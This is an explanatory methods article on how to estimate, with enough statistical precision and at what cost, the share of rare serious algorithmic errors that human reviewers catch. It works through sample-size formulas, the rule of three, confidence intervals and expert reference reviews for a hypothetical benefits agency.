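# How to measure the share of serious algorithmic errors that human reviewers catch when such errors are rare: sample size and cost

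## What the capture rate is and why rare errors make it hard to measure

Many public bodies and companies let an algorithm make or recommend a decision, then have a person check the result. Benefits offices do this with claims, and border agencies do it with face matches. The person is there largely to catch the algorithm's mistakes. The *capture rate* is the share of the algorithm's serious errors that reviewers overturn.

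Laws and official guidance in many countries call for such checks, though rarely with evidence that they work. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared 41 policies with the research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people cannot reliably do the job the policies give them. His conclusion is about the research as a whole, so a particular agency's reviewers could still catch nearly everything. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to assess oversight. An auditor can work through a checklist, such as whether the reviewer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is quick, but an organisation can meet every item on the list while its reviewers miss errors. The other way is to test whether reviewers detect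 bad outputs and override them, which takes far more money and expertise. Measuring the capture rate requires this second kind of test, and much of the expense arises because serious errors are rare.

### The four outcomes of a review

A *serious error* is an algorithmic decision or recommendation that is wrong and would do substantial harm if it stood. The institution writes down what counts as a serious error before the study starts, because staff who settled the definition afterwards would already have seen the reviewers' results. A benefits agency might count the wrongful refusal of a disabled claimant but not a payment that is two dollars short. The *serious-error rate* is the share of all algorithmic decisions that are serious errors before anyone reviews them. A *reviewer* checks the algorithm's output in ordinary work and can overturn it. *Overturned* decisions are those the reviewer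 changed, and *upheld* decisions are those the reviewer let stand. A *missed error* is a serious error among the upheld decisions.

For example, a hypothetical benefits agency uses an algorithm that makes 200,000 decisions a year, and a team of 20 people reviews them all. Of these decisions, 400 (1 in 500) are serious errors. The reviewers overturn 4,000 decisions, including 280 of the serious errors. They uphold the other 196,000, including the 120 serious errors they miss.

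| | Reviewer overturned | Reviewer upheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm seriously wrong | 280 | 120 (missed errors) | 400 |
| Algorithm right, or wrong only in a minor way | 3,720 | 195,880 | 199,600 |
| Total | 4,000 | 196,000 | 200,000 |

The capture rate uses the top row alone: 280 / (280 + 120) = 70%.

A real agency's ordinary records give only the bottom row of this table. With some work, the agency can also fill in the column of overturned decisions. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations in *Human review* to log the AI decisions that reviewers override, with the reasons. A logged reason is one reviewer's opinion, so sorting the 4,000 overturned decisions into serious errors and the rest requires a *reference review* of each, a slower expert re-examination that the study treats as the truth. Each reference review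 is assumed to take 6 hours and cost $400. Among the overturned decisions, 1 in 14 is a serious error, so an expert would find one about every two working weeks.

Among the upheld decisions, however, only 1 in 1,633 is a missed error, and nothing in the file marks it out. An expert drawing upheld cases at random and working 1,700 hours a year would take nearly six years on average to reach the first one. Some missed errors will come back as appeals, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that people may fail to object because they do not know the procedure or fear that it will count against them. Sometimes nobody has really looked at the upheld cases. In a case study on automated recruitment in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review every score but concentrates on the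 greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. If the tool has wrongly marked somebody red, the employer's records will still show a human decision.

The capture rate is very sensitive to this hidden cell. If the agency's reviewers had caught 280 serious errors and missed another 280, the capture rate would be 50%, but the share of upheld decisions that were seriously wrong would have risen only from 0.06% to 0.14%.

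Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that reviewers can also introduce new errors by overturning sound decisions. The capture rate does not include these errors.

### Why overturn rates and review times are poor substitutes

The overturn rate costs nothing to compute, but it doesn't determine the capture rate. Reviewers at the agency overturn 2% of decisions, and those 4,000 overturned decisions could include all 400 serious errors or none of them. Reviewers who overturned 2% of decisions at random would catch about 8 of the serious errors.

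Agreement rates have the same defect. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS therefore reasonably asks whether the officers were exercising any judgment of their own. The agreement rate can't answer that question, because the officers may have departed from the recommendations in exactly the cases where the system was wrong, or in cases where it was right.

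An overturn rate also depends on the algorithm, because a worse algorithm gives the same reviewers more decisions to overturn. In its March 2026 draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO notes that if reviewers regularly change automated decisions when people challenge them, the system itself may be performing badly.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. But an override rate that looks healthy does little to show that reviewers catch serious errors. The agency's reviewers overturn ten times as many decisions as there are serious errors, and they still miss 120 of those errors.

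Review time is not a much better measure. Too little time makes a proper check impossible, and the agency's reviewers, who each handle 10,000 decisions a year, have about ten minutes per case. But more time does not ensure that reviewers look in the right place, and a time log includes minutes spent on the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault.

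### Ability to detect errors and readiness to object

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the reviewer's task with signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for judgments on uncertain evidence. It separates two things that a capture rate combines: *sensitivity*, which is how well people can tell erroneous outputs from sound ones, and *response bias*, which is their tendency to report an error at a given level of evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply the framework to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and point out that someone must first choose a standard for unfairness. Defining a serious error also requires choosing a standard.

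The calculation takes two rates. The hit rate is the share of errors that reviewers reject, which here is the capture rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other decisions that they reject. Writing z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- response bias: c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

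At the agency the hit rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 3,720 / 199,600, or 1.9%. This gives a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about 0.8, where a positive c means reluctance to object. ("False alarm" is a little harsh, since some of the 3,720 will be sensible corrections of minor mistakes.)

Even with d′ fixed at 2.6, the capture rate changes with how readily reviewers object. If they overturned 5% of the decisions that were not serious errors, they would capture about 83% of the serious errors and overturn about 10,300 decisions in all. If they overturned only 0.5%, they would capture 51%. A manager can therefore raise the capture rate by telling staff to object more, without anyone getting better at spotting errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in the overseer's role, guards against this by recording whether the overseer named the criterion that the rejected output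 had violated. It illustrates its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. At the benefits agency, a 58% false-alarm rate would mean overturning about 116,000 decisions that were not serious errors, so the capture rate should be reported together with the false-alarm rate.

Sensitivity depends on the errors as well as on the reviewers. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) gave 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces each, with no time limit. Nine of the pairs showed different people whom one of four commercial face-recognition algorithms had wrongly matched. The pairs came from three bands of security settings, and in the strictest band the algorithm makes a false match between once in 100,000 and once in a million comparisons. Volunteers could catch false matches, but they did worse on those from the stricter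 settings, and their performance varied from one algorithm to another. They had not seen the algorithms' verdicts, so they did worse because the remaining errors looked more convincing, not because they deferred to the machine.

If this holds outside face recognition, a better algorithm may leave reviewers with fewer errors, but ones that are harder to see, so an agency that updates its software cannot assume that last year's capture rate still applies. Rarity alone may also cause reviewers to miss more errors. The EDPS describes a loss of vigilance among operators who seldom encounter an obvious failure, and each of the agency's reviewers encounters about 20 serious errors a year.

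A reviewer who has noticed an error still has to act on it. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring and intervention as separate processes, and intervention requires authority and willingness as well as understanding. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often after a correct output (17%) as after a planted error (21%), so their opinion of the AI's output was a poor predictor of what they did next. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists both detecting erroneous outputs and overriding them as measures of effective oversight. An error counts as caught in the capture rate only if the reviewer overturns the decision,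 so one that a reviewer doubts but lets stand counts as missed.

### Statistical terms for a capture-rate study

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated from a study's data. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true value. If experts find 100 serious errors and reviewers had overturned 70 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the capture rate is about 60% to 78%.

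*Power* is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Suppose an agency has promised a capture rate of 90%, but its reviewers actually catch 70% of serious errors. The study finds a shortfall only if reviewers with a true capture rate of 90% would produce a result that low less than 5% of the time. Its power is 35% with a sample of 10 serious errors and 96% with a sample of 50.

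A *stratum* is a group of cases that a study samples at its own rate. The agency could put the 4,000 overturned decisions in one stratum and check all of them, and put the upheld decisions in another and check 1 in 100, or 1,960 decisions. It could divide the upheld decisions further with a *risk score*, a number used to rank cases by how likely they are to contain a serious error.

When cases have different chances of being sampled, a plain count distorts the capture rate, and a *sampling weight* corrects it. The weight is one divided by a case's chance of selection, so each overturned decision in this example counts once and each upheld decision in the sample counts 100 times. If the experts find all 280 captured errors and one missed error, the plain count gives a capture rate of 280 / 281, or 99.6%. The weighted rate is 280 / (280 + 100), or 74%.

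An agency can also create its own test cases. An *inserted error* is a case that the agency knows to be wrong and places in reviewers' ordinary work to see whether they catch it.

### Why the number of errors matters more than the number of cases

The estimate of 74% is close to the truth, but it is based on one missed error. A 1-in-100 sample of the upheld decisions will contain 1.2 missed errors on average. About 30% of the time it will contain none, and the agency will compute a capture rate of 100%. If it contains two, the estimate will be 58%. The agency would spend about $2.4 million on 5,960 reference reviews, and its result would still depend on whether the sample included one more or one fewer missed error.

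Only the serious errors that a study finds can show how often reviewers catch them. A case that the algorithm decided correctly helps estimate the serious-error rate but not the capture rate, however carefully the expert examined it. If a second agency's algorithm makes a serious error in 1 decision out of 50, a random check of 500 decisions will find about 10. If reviewers had overturned 7 of those 10, the confidence interval for the capture rate would run from about 40% to 89%. The first agency, with a serious error in 1 decision out of 500, has to check 5,000 decisions to find about 10. The same 7 out of 10 would give it the same interval, but its study costs $2 million instead of $200,000.

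## Choosing the precision and calculating the size of a random sample

With only 10 serious errors, the agency could narrow its capture rate only to between about 40% and 89%, so it needs more errors. How many more depends on whether it wants to estimate the rate, show that the rate is above some minimum, or find out whether the rate has changed. The number of cases that experts must check also depends on how the agency defines a serious error.

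### Where to draw the line for "serious"

Defining serious errors more broadly makes them more common and the study cheaper. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* (Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI service's readings of 229 CT scans with the consensus of two senior radiologists. The service checked each scan for 16 conditions and got 423 of the resulting 3,664 readings wrong. The radiologists graded an error as minor if it would not affect the patient's care, intermediate if it would lead to further tests or follow-up, and major if it would probably change the treatment or the main diagnosis.

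The last column below gives how many readings experts would have to check to find 81 errors, enough to estimate a 70% capture rate to within 10 percentage points.

| Errors counted as serious | Number | Frequency | Readings to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 423 | 1 in 9 | 700 |
| Intermediate and major | 157 | 1 in 23 | 1,900 |
| Major only | 23 | 1 in 159 | 12,900 |

Widening the definition of a serious error also changes what the study measures. Of the 23 major errors, 20 were abnormalities that the AI had overlooked, but 62% of all its errors were false alarms. A capture rate for all 423 errors would mostly measure how well reviewers dismiss false alarms, and it could be high even if they failed to catch most of the overlooked liver lesions. An agency that widens its definition to save money may therefore get a precise estimate of how often reviewers catch errors that do little harm.

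### Estimating the capture rate

Suppose the agency wants to estimate its capture rate to within 10 points. Let c be the true capture rate and n the number of serious errors in the sample. Estimates from samples of this size vary around c with a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/n), and about 95% of them fall within z = 1.96 standard deviations. Setting that distance equal to d, the margin that the agency will accept, and solving for n gives:

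n = z²c(1 − c) / d²

The agency has to guess c before it starts. With c = 0.7 and d = 0.1, it needs 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² = 80.7, or about 81 serious errors. A guess of 0.9 would lower this to 35. A guess of 0.5 would raise it to 96, the highest number for any value of c, so an agency with no idea of its capture rate should use 0.5.

If 0.2% of cases contain a serious error, a random sample needs about 40,300 cases (80.7 / 0.002) to include the required 80.7 errors on average. At $400 for each reference review, reviewing the sample would cost about $16 million.

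Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, combine the two steps into one formula. They credit it to Buderer, who in 1996 added disease prevalence to the sample-size calculation for diagnostic tests. In medicine, *sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies. The capture rate has the same form, with reviewers in place of the test and serious errors in place of the disease. This meaning of sensitivity differs from the d′ of signal detection theory.

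Nechaev and colleagues used the same method. They expected a sensitivity of 81% and accepted a margin of 10 points, so they needed 59 scans that showed a given condition. They assumed an average prevalence of 25%, which brought the total to 59 / 0.25 = 236 scans. The agency needs about 170 times as many cases, almost entirely because its serious errors are 125 times rarer than those conditions.

The division by prevalence is easy to neglect. *Neonatal sepsis*, a study of a blood marker for infection in newborns, calculated that it needed 38 babies with confirmed sepsis. It increased this number and recruited 75 babies, which would supply 38 confirmed cases only if half the babies had the disease.

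The margin greatly affects the cost. Halving it quadruples the sample, as Malhotra and Indrayan point out, because the formula squares d. A margin of 5 points would require the agency to check about 161,000 cases, four-fifths of its decisions for the year, while a margin of 20 points would require about 10,100. Accepting 90% confidence instead of 95% reduces these sample sizes by about 30%.

Studying one kind of serious error separately also requires a large sample. If 100 of the agency's 400 serious errors are wrongful refusals of disabled claimants, measuring the capture rate for those alone to within 10 points again takes 161,000 cases. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a test for several respiratory infections, faced this problem. The researchers applied Buderer's method to an average prevalence of 10% and set a target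 of about 1,500 participants. That number could not ensure enough positive samples for the rarer infections, so they arranged to add stored and artificially prepared specimens.

Even for all serious errors together, a sample of 40,300 cases will contain 81 errors on average, so it may contain fewer. To have a 90% chance of finding at least 81, the agency should plan for about 46,500 cases. It also has to guess the serious-error rate. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 40,300 will contain about 40 serious errors, and the margin of error will be 14 percentage points instead of 10.

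The formula treats the year's decisions as examples of how the reviewers work in general. If the agency only wants to know what share of last year's 400 serious errors they caught, a smaller sample of about 33,600 cases is enough, because experts would then have seen a sixth of those errors.

All these figures assume that the reference review is always right.

### Showing that the capture rate exceeds a minimum

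An agency may care less about the exact rate than about whether its reviewers catch enough errors. It then needs a minimum acceptable rate, which it can calculate from the number of missed errors it could tolerate. Vardanega, Bobrowska and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study*, did this for a proposed test that would look for sickle cell disease in a fetus by analysing the mother's blood. Screening officials and other specialists told them that they could accept at most 9 missed cases a year in England, which required a sensitivity of at least 96%. A stricter limit of 2 missed cases required 99%. Similarly, if the benefits agency can tolerate missing 160 of 400 errors, its minimum capture rate is 60%.

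The number of serious errors needed depends on the minimum, c₀, and on the rate the agency expects to find, c₁:

n = [zα√(c₀(1 − c₀)) + zβ√(c₁(1 − c₁))]² / (c₁ − c₀)²

Here zα = 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing reviewers who are only at the minimum, and zβ = 0.84 gives 80% power. If the agency's reviewers really catch 70% of serious errors, the requirements are:

| Minimum to exceed | Serious errors needed | Cases to check |
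|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37 | 18,200 |
| 60% | 142 | 71,000 |
| 65% | 548 | 274,000 |

The agency makes only 200,000 decisions a year, so it couldn't show within a year that its reviewers exceed 65%.

Vardanega and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. With a minimum sensitivity of 96% and an expected sensitivity of 96.5%, they needed 12,448 affected pregnancies. Since about 4% of eligible pregnancies are affected, they would have had to test 315,824 pregnancies, or about 51 years' worth. If they expected 99% instead, they needed 225 affected pregnancies and 5,709 in all, less than one year's worth. They suggest assuming the higher figure, but only if earlier studies support it. A planner can make almost any study affordable by assuming a high sensitivity, but if the true sensitivity is lower than assumed, the study will probably fail to show that it meets the minimum, even when it does.

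A common mistake is to choose a sample so small that the study passes only if the result is at least as good as expected. Hirata, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program*, tested software that judges from endoscope images whether an early stomach cancer has spread beyond the inner lining. They expected a sensitivity of 85% and wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 75%. They calculated that this required 68 cases, because a result of 85% on 68 cases would just clear the minimum. But software with a true sensitivity of 85% will score below 85% about half the time, so 68 cases would have given a power of only about 50%. They doubled the number to 136, partly to study subgroups, which raised the power to about 84%. The software correctly identified 124 of the 136 cancers (91%), which was enough to pass.

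A study needs a much smaller sample when the gap between the minimum and the expected rate is larger. The protocol for *Gallium-68-labeled fibroblast activation protein inhibitor-46 PET*, a trial of a scan for pancreatic cancer, gives 93% power with 60 patients because the planners expected a sensitivity of 90% and had to show only that it exceeded 75%.

Reviewers who overturned every decision would meet a minimum set only for the capture rate. For diagnostic research, *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* recommends a second minimum for *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears, and counts a test as successful only if it exceeds both minimums. Following this advice adds almost nothing to an agency's costs, because its sample of 40,300 cases already includes about 40,200 that are not serious errors, enough to estimate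 the false-alarm rate to within about 0.13 percentage points.

### Detecting a change

An agency that has replaced its software or retrained its staff may want to know whether the capture rate has changed. It then needs two samples, one from before and one from after, and each adds its own random error to the comparison. With c̄ for the average of the two rates, the number of serious errors needed in each period is:

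n = [1.96√(2c̄(1 − c̄)) + 0.84√(c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂))]² / (c₁ − c₂)²

To detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of serious errors that reviewers catch, with 80% power, the agency needs about 293 serious errors in each period. It would have to check 146,600 cases both before and after the change, or nearly three-quarters of its decisions each year.

Large changes are far easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes 39 errors in each period, or about 19,200 cases. *Sensitivity, Specificity, Predictive Values, and Accuracy of Three Diagnostic Tests*, a dental study of ways to tell whether a local anaesthetic has failed, used the same formula and needed only 44 patients to distinguish a sensitivity of 84% from one of 100%. The agency can therefore afford a sample large enough to show that its reviewers have stopped catching most errors, but a decline of a few points a year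 could go on for a long time before any affordable sample revealed it.

### The rule of three and the clean-sample trap

Given the cost of 40,300 reference reviews, a manager might prefer to have experts check a few hundred upheld decisions for missed errors. If they check 300 and find none, the simple estimate is that there are no missed errors and the capture rate is 100%.

Suppose a random sample of n upheld decisions contains no missed errors. If p is the share of all upheld decisions that are missed errors, the chance of drawing such a sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any larger p would make such a sample even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

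If a sample of 300 upheld decisions contains no serious errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, or up to 1,960 missed errors among the agency's 196,000 upheld decisions. Even if the agency has checked all its overturned decisions and knows reviewers captured 280 serious errors, the capture rate could be as low as 280 / (280 + 1,960), or 12.5%.

A larger clean sample would rule out more, but the agency is less likely to get one:

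| Upheld decisions checked, none a missed error | Missed errors that could still exist | Lowest plausible capture rate | Chance of a clean sample with 120 missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,960 | 12.5% | 83% |
| 2,100 | 280 | 50% | 28% |
| 4,900 | 120 | 70% | 5% |

If an agency's reviewers catch 70% of serious errors, a plan to prove a capture rate of at least 50% by finding no missed errors in a sample of 2,100 cases would fail 72% of the time. If experts found one missed error in the sample, the lowest plausible capture rate would drop to about 39%.

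Finding no missed errors in the 300 cases is also weak evidence that the reviewers are good rather than mediocre. With 120 missed errors, a sample of 300 upheld decisions has an 83% chance of containing none of them. With 280 missed errors, a capture rate of 50%, the chance is still 65%, or 0.78 times as high.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests in which researchers try to provoke harmful answers from an AI model. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of the 520 prompts in one public test set could still have a true rate of 0.57%. Such a clean result is 0.77 times as likely if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 2,000, so it provides almost no evidence for either rate over the other. Kaur still considers clean results useful, because a few hundred trials without a harmful answer are evidence against a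 high enough rate of harm, and researchers can calculate beforehand how many trials they need.

Drug regulators have long used the rule of three for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature to 1975, and warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. The agency should likewise treat 12.5% as an upper limit and not report it as an estimate.

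If an agency intends to rely on the bound, it should choose its limit before seeing the results. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends that organisations accept software for reading invoices and bank statements only if the upper bound on critical errors, not just the observed rate, is below a limit set in advance. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 upheld decisions are missed errors, the agency would need to check 2,995 upheld decisions and find no missed errors. Even then, its capture rate could be as low as 59%.

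A review team that assesses its own work also has an incentive to choose a small sample. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes this incentive in searches for documents in lawsuits, where lawyers want to know a search's *recall*, the share of the relevant documents that it retrieved. Webber observes that people who evaluate their own searches and report only a single estimate have reason to check fewer of the unretrieved documents, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain a relevant one.

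### Which confidence interval to use

The most familiar formula for a 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed proportion. It approximates the possible results by a normal curve centred on p̂, and works well when n is large and p̂ is not close to 0% or 100%. With few errors it can fail badly. The curve is symmetric, so the interval can extend past 100%. If reviewers caught every error in the sample, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

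| Errors caught | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% | 60% to 78% | 60% to 79% |

An *exact* interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the true probability of each possible count. It leaves out a capture rate only if a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance at that rate. This guarantees that the interval contains the true capture rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary. A *Wilson* interval still uses the normal curve, but calculates the spread for each capture rate it considers instead of only for the observed one. It stays between 0% and 100% and has some width even when reviewers caught every error in the sample.

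For samples of 20, Webber calculated how often each kind of 95% interval contains the true proportion, averaged over all possible proportions. Intervals from the normal approximation contained it 85.1% of the time, but almost never when the true proportion was near 0% or 100%. Exact intervals averaged 97.7% and Wilson intervals 95.3%. For language model evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against the normal approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred test questions. It found that bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, also perform poorly. When a sample contains no matches, *SignalCount* (2026), a system that estimates how many documents in a collection meet some criterion, replaces the interval of zero to zero with an upper bound similar to the rule of three, at 90% confidence.

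If the agency draws one random sample from all its decisions, it can calculate a Wilson interval from the serious errors it finds. Every error has the same chance of selection, so caught and missed errors appear in roughly their true proportions.

The calculation is harder if the agency checks overturned decisions at a higher rate than upheld ones, because the estimate then depends on a few heavily weighted missed errors. Webber examined this situation for recall, the share of relevant documents that a search retrieves. Retrieved documents correspond to overturned decisions, and relevant documents left behind correspond to missed errors. In one example, a search retrieved 1,000 relevant documents and left another 3,000 among 100,000 unretrieved documents, so its true recall was 25%. Webber calculated that if assessors checked random samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents,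 the estimate would average 31%.

The estimate is too high on average because finding too few relevant documents in the unretrieved sample raises it more than finding too many lowers it. The sample should contain 3 relevant documents on average, which gives an estimate of 25% if we ignore random variation in the retrieved sample. If the assessors find 5, the estimate falls to 17%, but if they find only 1, it rises to 50%, and if they find none, it rises to 100%. Webber found that the bias is greatest when relevant documents are rare among the unretrieved ones, the sample is small and recall is low.

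The agency's estimates would have the same bias. If experts checked all 4,000 overturned decisions and 1,960 upheld ones, the estimated capture rate would average about 75% over many repetitions, compared with a true rate of 70%. If they checked only 300 upheld decisions, it would average 88%. The estimate from that smaller study could never be near 70%. It would be 100% about five times out of six, and nearly always 30% or less the rest of the time.

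Webber tested nine kinds of interval on simulated searches and recommends one that uses a *beta-binomial* distribution. The method estimates the errors in each group separately:

1. Start with an assumption about the share of errors in the group that gives the data nearly all the influence.
2. Use the sample to work out how likely each possible total number of errors in the group is.
3. Draw a total for each group at random according to those probabilities, and calculate the capture rate that the totals imply.
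4. Repeat the draw many times (Webber used 40,000) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In simulations of legal searches where relevant documents were rare, Webber's intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time. Intervals from the normal approximation contained it 86% of the time, and those from the plain formula for a proportion 70% of the time. Webber also recalculated results from a 2009 evaluation of legal search teams. For a team with an estimated recall of 78%, the normal approximation gave an interval from 49% to 107%, and the recommended method gave 45% to 93%.

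For the agency's sample of 1,960 upheld decisions, which contained one missed error, Webber's method gives an interval of about 38% to 96% around the estimate of 74%.

### Differences between reviewers

The sample sizes above treat each serious error as a separate piece of evidence. But reviewers differ, and someone who overlooks one error may overlook the next for the same reason. Two errors that went to the same person then reveal less about how review works in general than two that went to different people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of errors by a *design effect*:

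design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the average number of sampled serious errors per reviewer, and ρ measures how much capture rates differ between reviewers. ρ is 0 if all reviewers have the same capture rate and 1 if each catches either everything or nothing. With an average capture rate of 70%, a ρ of 0.1 means individual rates have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so roughly two-thirds of reviewers catch between 56% and 84%.

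If 81 errors are spread over the agency's 20 reviewers, m is about 4 and the design effect is 1.3. The agency then needs about 106 errors instead of 81, or 53,000 cases. This is still too few, because spreading 106 errors over the same 20 reviewers raises m to 5.3 and the design effect to 1.43. Repeating the calculation until the result stops changing gives about 123 errors, or 61,500 cases. With only 20 reviewers, no number of cases can bring the margin below about 6 points, because a different 20 reviewers might have been better or worse at catching errors.

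The agency needs this allowance to predict how well review will work after staff turnover, but not to estimate the existing team's capture rate for last year. A random sample of all last year's decisions already includes each reviewer's work in the right proportion.

Errors can also be related because the cases are related. Lonkar warns against treating invoices from one supplier, or statements from one account, as independent. If a fault in the agency's software wrongly refused 40 claimants in the same way, the reviewers might catch nearly all of these errors or nearly none, so the 40 might provide little more evidence than a single error.

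Managers may also want a capture rate for each reviewer, to decide who needs training. But each reviewer encounters only about 20 serious errors a year, so even if experts checked every decision a reviewer handled in a year, a capture rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If all 20 reviewers were equally good, chance alone would typically put the best and worst results nearly 40 points apart. To reduce the margin to 10 points, experts would have to check all of a reviewer's decisions for four years.

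## Establishing the truth about each case

All the sample sizes so far were calculated as if the experts who re-examine cases never make mistakes. Experts do make mistakes, and because serious errors are so rare, a reference review that judges 99.5% of sound decisions correctly can still produce an estimate of the capture rate that is off by 50 percentage points.

### Rereading the file or finding out the facts

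The cheapest reference review has an expert read the same file the reviewer saw. This can reveal a misapplied rule, but it often won't reveal that a fact is missing. If a doctor's letter never reached the agency, the decision to refuse the claim will look sound to everyone who reads the file. To find such errors, the expert has to call the claimant, request the medical records again or check earnings with the employer.

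An audit of cervical smears, slides of cells that laboratories examine for early signs of cancer, suggests how much rereading can miss. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, had three pathologists re-examine 374 slides that Polish laboratories had reported as normal, all from women who developed cervical cancer within three and a half years. At least two of the pathologists judged 91 of the slides (24%) to be normal. In those cases the disease may have started later, or the clinician may not have collected the abnormal cells, a failure that rereading the slide could not have revealed.

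Even when all the facts are known, deciding whether an error was serious may take judgment, and medical researchers often give such questions to a panel. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies that used panels in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. Most panels had two or three members. The researchers think this is rather few for cases difficult enough to need a panel, and suggest an odd number if the members vote.

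Panels can also consider what happened later, such as how a patient's illness developed. The benefits agency could use the outcomes of appeals in the same way, but only some claimants appeal, so experts would find errors more easily in their cases than in others.

### Hiding the earlier decisions from the experts

An expert who knows what the reviewer decided may look less hard for an error if the reviewer upheld the algorithm's decision, and may readily agree that it was wrong if the reviewer overturned it. Both tendencies raise the measured capture rate. Seeing the algorithm's recommendation can also lead the expert into the same mistake as the reviewer. In diagnostic research, *incorporation bias* arises when a panel sees the result of the test under study and gives it too much weight, which makes the test look more accurate than it is.

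The agency should therefore remove the algorithm's output and the reviewer's notes from each file, and shuffle overturned and upheld decisions together. The experts then decide each claim afresh, and somebody else compares their answers with the algorithm's. The experts can make mistakes if they needed the information that was removed. Two of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed dealt with this by having the panel decide twice, first without the test result and then with it. An agency that did the same could see how many verdicts changed.

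Experts should also have no reason to expect many errors. In the Polish audit, the pathologists knew the study was about missed abnormalities, but not that most of the slides were randomly chosen controls. Of the 830 controls that laboratories had first read as normal, the pathologists called 198 (24%) abnormal. The laboratories may have missed some abnormalities, but ordinary screening had found them in only 2.6% of smears nationwide. Macios and colleagues suspect the pathologists found so many partly because they expected them.

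### Settling disagreements and running a pilot

If two experts judge each case separately, the agency can accept the verdicts on which they agree and send the rest to a third expert or a meeting. Separate judgments reduce the number of cases that need discussion and reveal how often experts disagree. In a meeting, members influence one another, which can improve or worsen their verdicts. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of patients who had fainted, used a similar procedure. The study accepted a diagnosis if the first doctor, a research doctor and a year of follow-up all supported it. Three outside specialists judged the remaining cases and met in person only when they could not agree.

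The benefits agency should not give its reviewer a vote in this way, because every error the reviewer missed would then start with one vote for the wrong answer. It should also write down its rule for handling disagreements before the study. Only 29 of the 81 panel studies reported how they handled disagreements.

Using two experts per case would raise the cost of reviewing 40,300 cases from $16 million to $32 million. The agency might reasonably use one expert for most cases, but it should first run a pilot in which several experts judge the same cases. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear disorder, researchers divided the patients between two panels of three but assigned 20 patients to both to compare the panels' verdicts.

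The percentage of cases on which experts agree can be misleading. Two experts who each marked a random 0.5% of decisions as errors would agree on 99% of cases, but would almost never mark the same decision. *Kappa* corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 if experts agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. The three Polish pathologists each had about 30 years of experience, but their kappa on the control slides was only 0.14. The programme chose its next auditors by testing candidates on a standard set of slides.

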